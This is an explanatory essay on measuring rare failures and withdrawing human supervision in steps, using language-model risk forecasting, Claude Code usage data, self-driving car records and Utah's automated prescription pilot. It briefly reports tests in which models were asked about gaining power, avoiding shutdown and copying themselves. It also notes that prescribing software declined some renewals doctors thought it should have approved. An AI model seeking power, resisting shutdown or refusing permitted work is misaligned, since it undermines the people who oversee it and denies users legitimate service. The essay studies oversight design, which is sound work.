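A test of 900 cases without a failure cannot rule out a failure rate of one in 300, and a popular model may handle 90,000 similar cases in a short time. A language model can respond differently each time it receives the same query, so a query that produced a safe answer in the test may still have a one in 10,000 chance of producing a dangerous one. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from a small test by estimating the probability that each query produces the unwanted behaviour. They either sample many responses or calculate the probability from those the model assigns to words.

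The next step uses extreme value theory, like the near-miss method for cars. Let p be the probability for the riskiest query among n. Jones and colleagues found that it approximately follows

−log p = C × n^(−k),

and they estimate C and k from the ten riskiest queries in the test. Suppose the riskiest of 100 queries has a probability of 10⁻⁶ and the riskiest of 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. The size of the exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. Another third off gives about one in 460 for the riskiest of 10,000 queries, and a third off that gives one in 60 for the riskiest of 100,000. Behaviour that looked negligible in the test would then be quite likely to appear in use.

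Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using models from Anthropic's Claude 3 and 3.5 families. When they used 900 queries to forecast the riskiest of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 86% of the time. Across their wider set of comparisons, forecasts were that close 72% of the time. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the queries. A tenfold error is large, but a forecast that far off can still distinguish a one in 100 risk from a one in a million risk.

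The researchers also gave a model 100,000 different sets of background instructions and asked it multiple-choice questions about gaining power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. When no instructions in the test had raised the probability of the bad answer above 50%, the forecast of its highest probability was off by an average of 14 percentage points. A model's multiple-choice answers may be a poor guide to what it does with real tools.

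The method assumes that queries in use come from the same mix as those in the test, so it does not cover new kinds of work or attackers who adapt. The experiments extrapolated by a factor of at most 1,000 and dealt with single responses, whereas an agent's worst action may come after 200 steps. A company could adapt the method by restarting an agent 1,000 times from one decision, such as what to do when a login fails, and counting how often it deletes something. Repeating this for several hundred decisions would be expensive, but it could reveal a risk before an agent in use deleted a database. Jones and colleagues suggest monitoring systems in use in the same way, by tracking the highest probability seen so far.

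### Whether users' trust is evidence

People who use an agent every day build up their own informal record of its performance, which may be why they move from approving its actions to watching it. In Anthropic's study of its coding agent, Claude Code, people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for those who had reached 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns (the stretches of work between the agent starting and stopping), compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions.

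Anthropic argues that experienced users are not necessarily supervising less, only differently. That is plausible, but the rise in interruptions does not show that they are more vigilant. Someone who has turned off approval requests can no longer correct the agent by refusing one, so the main alternative is to interrupt it. Automatic approval and interruptions both roughly doubled, as one would expect if people stayed about as watchful and only changed their method. Many interruptions also had little to do with danger. In 32%, the user was supplying missing technical context or a correction, and in 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

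Some of the change may not reflect trust. Claude Code asks for approval by default, and Anthropic acknowledges that some users may just be adjusting it to suit their preferences. People who had bad experiences may also have stopped using it before they reached 750 sessions. Habit is another possible cause, since testers in Anthropic's later experiment caught fewer dangerous commands as a session went on. Users have plenty of time to form habits, as people now use Claude Code for an average of 20 hours a week, according to a follow-up by Anthropic.

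Experience can justify some of this trust. After 750 sessions, a user knows well how often the agent misunderstands a request or writes code that doesn't work. But 750 sessions without a disaster, such as a lost database, rule out only disaster rates above one in 250 sessions. Someone who starts three sessions a day could still lose a database about every three months.

Results from Anthropic's staff are better evidence of reliability because they include whether tasks succeeded. Between August and December 2025, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. However, Claude judged which tasks had succeeded, and Anthropic's staff may be unusually good at using the agent.

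Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person nearly five hours, while 99.9% of turns in Claude Code ended within about 45 minutes. Anthropic bases its conclusion on this comparison but warns that the two figures measure different things. A 50% success rate is also a weak reason to give an agent more freedom. If the chance of failure stays constant throughout a task, an agent with a 50% chance of completing a five-hour task has a 99% chance only on tasks of about four minutes or less, so users who watch closely may be judging the risk correctly.

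In Anthropic's data from other companies' agents, people appeared to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex ones. If people matched their supervision to the agent's reliability, they would watch the hardest tasks most closely. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and that experienced users may bring more of the complex work. Neither explanation gives a reason to think that the agent fails less often on complex tasks.

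## Withdrawing supervision in steps

An operator deciding whether to remove a supervisor has to compare the harm that person prevents with what they cost. Let r again be the rate of failures that will cause harm unless somebody steps in, and m the share of them that the supervisor misses. If the average harm costs L, and the supervisor costs S per mile or per task, removing the supervisor makes sense when

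r(1 − m)L < S.

Suppose a safety driver costs $30 an hour, or $1.20 a mile at 25 miles an hour. The driver catches 80% of the car's serious failures, each of which would otherwise do $3 million of harm on average. The driver is then worth paying for if the car has a serious failure more often than once every two million miles.

The time available to intervene affects m. If a failure does its harm before anyone can react, m is 1, and removing the supervisor does not add to that harm. Severity and the chance of undoing the damage affect L. Deleting a database may destroy an hour's work if a backup survives, or the whole business if none does, so a backup that the agent cannot reach may do more good than a reviewer, for less money. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* applies a similar rule to trials of AI in regulated work. The office is less willing to allow a test when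 a wrong answer would do more harm or the harm would be harder to undo.

Nobody knows r exactly, so the operator has to average over its possible values, and an unlikely but bad value can dominate the average. Suppose engineers are 90% sure that the car has a serious failure once in 10 million miles, but see a 10% chance that it has one every 200,000. The average is one failure in about 1.7 million miles, so the driver should stay, even though the car is probably five times safer than it needs to be. A million miles of operation would nearly settle which rate is right, because the car would have about five serious failures at the higher rate and probably none at the lower one. If only a few cars drive those miles, a problem will do far less harm before anyone notices it than it would in a large fleet.

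The company saves S when the driver leaves, but other people on the road bear much of L. Unless the law makes the company pay for the harm, it has a reason to remove the driver too early.

### The cost of waiting

*The Enemy of Good*, a 2017 RAND report by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, argues that if self-driving cars are already safer than human drivers, keeping them off the road until they are nearly perfect leads to avoidable deaths. Suppose, for illustration, that human drivers kill 1,000 people a year on certain roads and machines would kill 900. Each year of waiting then means 100 more deaths. Waiting ten years for a machine that is 90% safer means 1,000 more deaths, with no benefit if the machines would have improved just as fast in service.

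This assumes that somebody knows the machines would kill 900. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (Koopman and Wagner, 2020) points out that Kalra and Groves treated the car's safety at launch as perfectly known and only its later improvement as uncertain. A real company does not know at launch whether its cars will cause more or fewer deaths than human drivers.

Suppose human drivers kill 1,000 people a year, and there is a two-thirds chance that the machines would kill 800 and a one-third chance that they would kill 1,500. Replacing all the drivers at once would then cause 33 extra deaths in the first year, on average. Replacing a tenth of them would cause about three, and by the end of the year the company would know which kind of machine it had, because it would have seen roughly 80 deaths or roughly 150. If it had the safer kind, every later year with the full fleet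 would save 200 lives. If the company waited instead, it would avoid the three deaths but learn nothing about how the machines behave in service. A small start is not always best, though. If the chance of the more dangerous kind were only one in five, replacing all the drivers at once would save 60 lives in the first year, on average, while replacing a tenth of them would save only about six.

In hindsight, waiting would have led to more injury crashes in Waymo's case. By the company's own comparison, its cars had about 840 fewer injury crashes by June 2026 than human drivers would have had over the same distance. But the people deciding whether to let the cars start did not have this comparison, because it required data from those miles.

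### Expanding after each clean period

*Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) examines how quickly a system's operation can be expanded from a small start. It calculates how much further the system can operate before the chance of an accident exceeds some limit, such as 10%, rather than trying to show that the system will be safe for its whole life. If that period passes without an accident, the longer record supports a larger next step.

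The assessor supplies one number, P, the probability before the trial that the system has no fault that could cause an accident. The method is a form of conservative Bayesian inference, so it assumes the least favourable failure rate for a system that does have faults. Let x be the chance that such a faulty system would have got through the trial so far. After a clean record, the chance of no accident during k times as much further operation is at least

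[P + (1 − P)x^(1 + k)] / [P + (1 − P)x],

using whichever x makes the result lowest. If a faulty system is very bad, the trial would probably have exposed it. If it is only slightly bad, it will probably get through the next period too. The worst case lies in between.

With P = 0.8 and k = 3, the worst x is about 0.61, and the formula gives 90%. An assessor who was 80% sure of the system at the start can therefore allow three times as much operation as it has already completed, with at most about a 10% chance of an accident. Bishop and colleagues apply this to a small test fleet:

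| Month | Cars | Clean vehicle-months beforehand | Further vehicle-months allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | none |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 9 | 4 | 12 |
| 4 onwards | 9 | 13 | 39 |

If the fleet stays at nine cars, the last allowance covers another 4.3 months.

The formula alone cannot justify the first month of operation, because before the system has operated, it guarantees only the assessor's original 80%. The chance of an accident could therefore be as high as 20%, so people need some other protection during that month, such as a safety driver. The miles driven that month count in full only if the company can show that the driver was not preventing accidents.

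Few engineers would give an 80% chance that a road car's software has no dangerous faults. Bishop and colleagues suggest that, for a short early period, an assessor can instead be 80% sure that the car has at most one accident in 100 million kilometres. If each car drives 10,000 kilometres a month, the chance of an accident in 100 vehicle-months would then be at most 1%, well below the 10% limit. Substituting a low accident rate for freedom from faults works less well as the fleet drives further.

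An assessor needs less confidence at the start if the steps are smaller. To keep the risk of each step at 5%, an assessor needs P = 0.82 to double the record in one step, 0.50 to extend it by a fifth, and only 0.07 to extend it by 4%. But a doubtful system is still risky over many small steps. Doubling the record takes about 18 steps of 4%, and by the same formula an assessor with P = 0.07 could face a 58% chance of an accident along the way. A regulator should therefore limit the risk of the whole programme as well as the risk of each step.

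A growing fleet uses up its allowance faster. If a company adds cars at a steady pace, the total distance grows with the square of time, so a factor of k in distance becomes √(k + 1) − 1 in calendar time. With k = 3, a clean year supports one more year for a growing fleet, compared with three for a fleet of constant size. In another example from the paper, five clean years support 7.2 more at the same rate of production, but only 5.8 if the company opens a second, identical production line.

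Rushby and colleagues extend their account of aircraft certification in the same way. Six trouble-free months with a small fleet support operating a larger one for the next six. The method assumes that neither the system nor its use changes between steps, which suits aircraft because their software rarely changes. Bishop and colleagues think it could cover the whole life of a self-driving truck in a mine, but only the early period of a self-driving car on public roads. Developers update such cars often, and a large fleet will eventually have an accident even if the cars are acceptably safe.

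A company can also withdraw supervision of a software agent one kind of action at a time. It might first let the agent read files and run tests without approval, then make reversible changes, and leave deletions and payments until last. For each kind, the number of actions the agent has already taken correctly limits how many more it should take before the next review. P is hard to justify for a language model. Nobody can be 80% sure that one would never delete the wrong thing, but an engineer might be 80% sure that a simple program for blocking deletions would never fail.

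### Whether the public should be part of the test

Koopman objects that removing the driver to find out whether a car is safe is itself unsafe, even when done in steps. Pedestrians have not agreed to take part, and the early steps reveal little about rare harms. The 13 vehicle-months in the example come to about 81,000 miles. A car 100 times as deadly as human drivers would have a 92% chance of covering that distance without killing anyone. The formula keeps the risk of the next step low mainly by keeping the step short.

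Koopman and Wagner accept that some uncertainty about a self-driving car's safety will remain at launch, because only large-scale operation can remove it. In return, they set four conditions, which also apply to small pilots. The company must test as much as is practical, and the results must give it reason to expect that the car will be safe enough. It must follow established engineering practice. After launch, it must watch for near misses and other warning signs and correct their causes, without waiting for crashes to accumulate. It must also have a safety culture in which nobody excuses a low initial standard by promising to fix the software later.

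Even a very large test programme can miss many kinds of rare events. Koopman and Wagner imagine a company that records 100 million miles of driving to use in its simulations. If 100 different events each happen on average once in 100 million miles, about 37 of them will be missing from the recordings, and one of those 37 will occur about every 2.7 million miles.

Koopman is right that a company should not remove the driver merely because the trial is small. The expected harm should already be acceptable, given everything the company knows. Small steps then limit the damage if the company is wrong. The fourth condition will be the hardest for outsiders to check. Uber had operators, cameras and rules before the crash in Tempe, but its managers rarely watched the video.

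### How Waymo decides to release

Companies justify a release with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The main claim might be that a car can drive without supervision in a certain district. Narrower claims, such as that the car stops for school buses, support the main claim and are themselves supported by tests or records. UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous products, requires the company to keep updating the case with results from operation. Koopman and Wagner want measurable indicators tied to the case's claims. For the school bus claim, one could be the number of illegal passes per 1,000 stopped buses. If the rate exceeds a set limit, the claim is false, and so is any conclusion that depends on it.

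Waymo uses a safety case and a readiness review before removing the driver. It separately assesses the hardware, the driving behaviour and service operations, such as remote help and emergency response. Its senior safety and engineering staff then decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Waymo has published the method but not all the evidence behind any particular release, so outsiders can judge whether the method is sensible but not whether the evidence was good enough. In 2025, a software release caused its cars to pass stopped school buses, which shows that an internal review can miss a serious fault.

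The company also enters new cities in steps, as it did in San Diego and Tampa. It removes the drivers first and then gradually opens the cars to the public. These steps limit who rides in the cars, but pedestrians and other drivers face the risk from the first driverless mile. Their risk depends more on the number of cars than on who is allowed to ride.

Twelve weeks of driving in a new city can provide useful evidence about injuries. If 50 cars each drove as much as the average Waymo, they would cover about 800,000 miles in that time. If none of them had an injury crash, that would be just enough to show with 95% confidence that their injury crash rate was no higher than the human rate in Waymo's own comparison. The same miles would provide almost no evidence about deaths, so the company has to rely on its record elsewhere and its reasons for thinking that the new city is no more dangerous.

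### Utah's trial of automated prescriptions

Utah is testing a gradual withdrawal of supervision in medicine. Doctronic, a health technology company, has software that questions patients and decides whether to renew prescriptions a doctor has already written. The software cannot start a new treatment, change a dose or handle controlled substances. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, lists 192 medicines and sets out three phases. For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews each renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, a doctor reviews each one afterwards. After that, doctors check between 5% and 10% of renewals every month.

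Reviewing afterwards makes more sense here than it would for driving, because a wrong renewal often does its harm over days or weeks. A doctor who checks soon after the software has sent it can still prevent much of the damage. The monthly sample can reveal that errors have become more common, but it will not stop most of them. If it covers 10% of renewals, doctors never see the other 90%.

The original threshold of 250 decisions provided weak evidence about 192 medicines. The software could make no mistakes in those decisions and still have a true error rate of 1.2%, and most of the decisions might concern a few common drugs. The state has since tightened the rule. According to the office's FAQ, each group of medicines now needs 250 prescriptions of its own and the state's approval before it can move to the second phase. Correct renewals of blood pressure pills therefore no longer help qualify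 the software to renew blood thinners in that phase. If the groups are the nine classes in the original drug list, the total rises to 2,250 prescriptions. The state also removed two drugs from the list: butalbital, a sedative used in headache pills, and flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats.

In April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the trial's immediate suspension. It complained that nobody had consulted it, and warned that patients who keep renewing without an assessment may stay on outdated or poorly chosen treatment for months or years. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) rejected the suspension because a doctor was still approving every renewal. That addresses the fear of immediate harm, but not the Board's worry about long-term treatment, because a renewal can look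 reasonable each time even if the patient should have changed drugs a year ago. The requirement that patients see a doctor at regular intervals protects better against this, if the intervals are short enough.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives the results of the first five months. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the doctor wanted more information and a second doctor looked at the case. In total, 97% of the recommended renewals were accepted by at least one doctor. Doctors thought the software had been too cautious in 31% of the cases it declined to renew.

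The 97% is biased upward because the second doctor saw only the renewals that the first had questioned, so the second review could only raise the agreement rate. A fairer check would also send some of the approved renewals to a second doctor. If the 97% is nevertheless correct, the software would wrongly renew about two prescriptions for every 100 requests once doctors stopped checking beforehand. Many of these errors would be harmless. *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, an early update from the Utah Office of AI Policy, says that none of the disagreements reported by then carried more than a minor-to-moderate risk, and that nobody had reported a serious safety incident. Outside testers had found weaknesses that someone might exploit to misuse the system deliberately.

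The reviewing doctors worked for Doctronic, though the state has begun an independent review. They may also have approved some renewals out of habit, as the software testers in Anthropic's experiment approved dangerous commands. The agreement rate could therefore be high because the software is good or because the reviewers are not looking closely. Mixing in a few renewals known to be wrong would show how many such errors the doctors miss.

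The original agreement also doesn't make clear whether 91% is a pass. It requires Doctronic to report how often doctors agree with its software, but sets no minimum. A rate of 91% would not meet the state's terms for Legion Health, another company in the programme. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, doctors must agree with more than 98% of the decisions made by Legion Health's software on the first 250 requests and more than 99% on the next 1,000.

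About seven months into the trial, doctors were still approving every renewal in advance. The 12-month agreement ran until October 2026, and any extension needed a new decision by the state. By then the trial had tested how well the software works under supervision, but not what happens when supervision is relaxed. Under Utah's general rules, a company that misses a benchmark does not advance, however much time has passed. The state also counts handing a difficult case to a doctor as correct behaviour.

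### When supervision should return

The operator should decide beforehand what will bring the supervisor back, because after a failure people can always find reasons to treat it as an exception. The clearest case is a serious failure that the system caused. Suppose the goal is at most one serious accident in 100 million kilometres, and the car causes one in its first 100,000. A car that met the goal would have at most a 0.1% chance of an accident that early, so bad luck is a poor explanation. The death in San Francisco in which a speeding car hit an empty Waymo at a red light belongs in the crash statistics, but it is not a reason to bring the supervisor back, because a safety driver could not have prevented it.

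For less serious failures, the operator can set a number that triggers the return of supervision. Suppose a fleet is expected to average four minor crashes a month, and the operator brings the drivers back after any month with nine or more. If the true rate stays at four, this will happen by chance about once every four years. If the rate doubles, it will happen after about two and a half months on average. A lower limit would reveal the change sooner but cause more false alarms, so it makes sense to set low limits where bringing supervisors back is cheap.

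A new software version should start on a small part of the fleet, to limit the failures that occur between discovering a fault and repairing it. In the school bus case, the repair took Waymo several weeks. If only a tenth of the cars had been running the faulty version, there would have been about a tenth as many illegal passes in that time. Starting small does not necessarily reduce the number of failures before somebody notices the fault, because with a tenth of the cars, failures occur a tenth as often and it may take ten times as long to see enough of them. The same approach suits a new setting, such as a snowy city or a new class of drugs, where the old record covers only part of what the system will encounter.

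Supervision should also return when data is missing, as the Cruise case illustrates. On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over, dragging her underneath. A person behind the wheel might not have prevented the impact, but would probably have known not to move the car again. On October 24, California suspended Cruise's driverless permits. The state accused the company of misrepresenting safety information and of not showing state officials the footage of the dragging at their first meeting. Two days later, Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide.

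The accident revealed a dangerous fault in one manoeuvre, which engineers could try to repair, but the dispute about the footage raised doubts about everything else the company had reported. A regulator who cannot trust the log cannot tell a clean record from an incomplete one, so the miles it records lose most of their value as evidence. In 2024, Cruise returned to the roads with people behind the wheel, first in Phoenix and later in Dallas and Houston. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December, before Cruise had resumed a driverless service.

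Restoring human supervision helps only if the supervisor can stop the failure. If an agent can delete a database with one command, the operator has to require approval before each such command or take away the permission. If a car hits children who step out suddenly, a safety driver would often be too slow to prevent it, so the operator has to lower the speed or withdraw the cars from streets where children are likely to step out. The restriction can be narrow when the fault is well understood, but when nobody knows the cause, it should cover every situation in which the fault could appear.

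### Regaining confidence after a death

After an accident, a company may prefer to blame bad luck and ask to continue. In Bishop and colleagues' formula for staged growth, one accident removes all confidence, because it disproves the assumption that the system has no dangerous fault. Zhao and colleagues start from a less extreme assumption, so they can calculate how much clean driving would offset one death.

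If an assessor starts out 90% sure that a car is 100 times safer than human drivers, and the car has a fatal crash after 69 million miles without one, it would need about 1.5 billion more miles without a death to offset the crash. At four million miles a week, this would take about seven years.

A longer record does not necessarily make it easier to recover from a death. By the same formula, about 840 million clean miles would support a stricter claim of at most one death per billion miles. After one death, restoring that claim would take nearly 14 billion more clean miles. For extremely long records, the extra distance required falls and levels off at about 9.2 billion miles, which is the average distance between deaths for a car that only just meets the engineering goal.

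These distances come from a worst-case method and assume that the company changes nothing and offers no new evidence. They show that driving more miles is an impractical way to resolve doubts after a suspicious death. But if engineers find the cause, reproduce it in a test and show that a repair removes it, the assessor has new grounds for confidence that do not depend on billions of miles. The repaired car is a new version, so it should begin again with few cars and with a supervisor wherever one can help. If engineers cannot find the cause, the company has no good reason to expect a longer wait before the next death than before the first.
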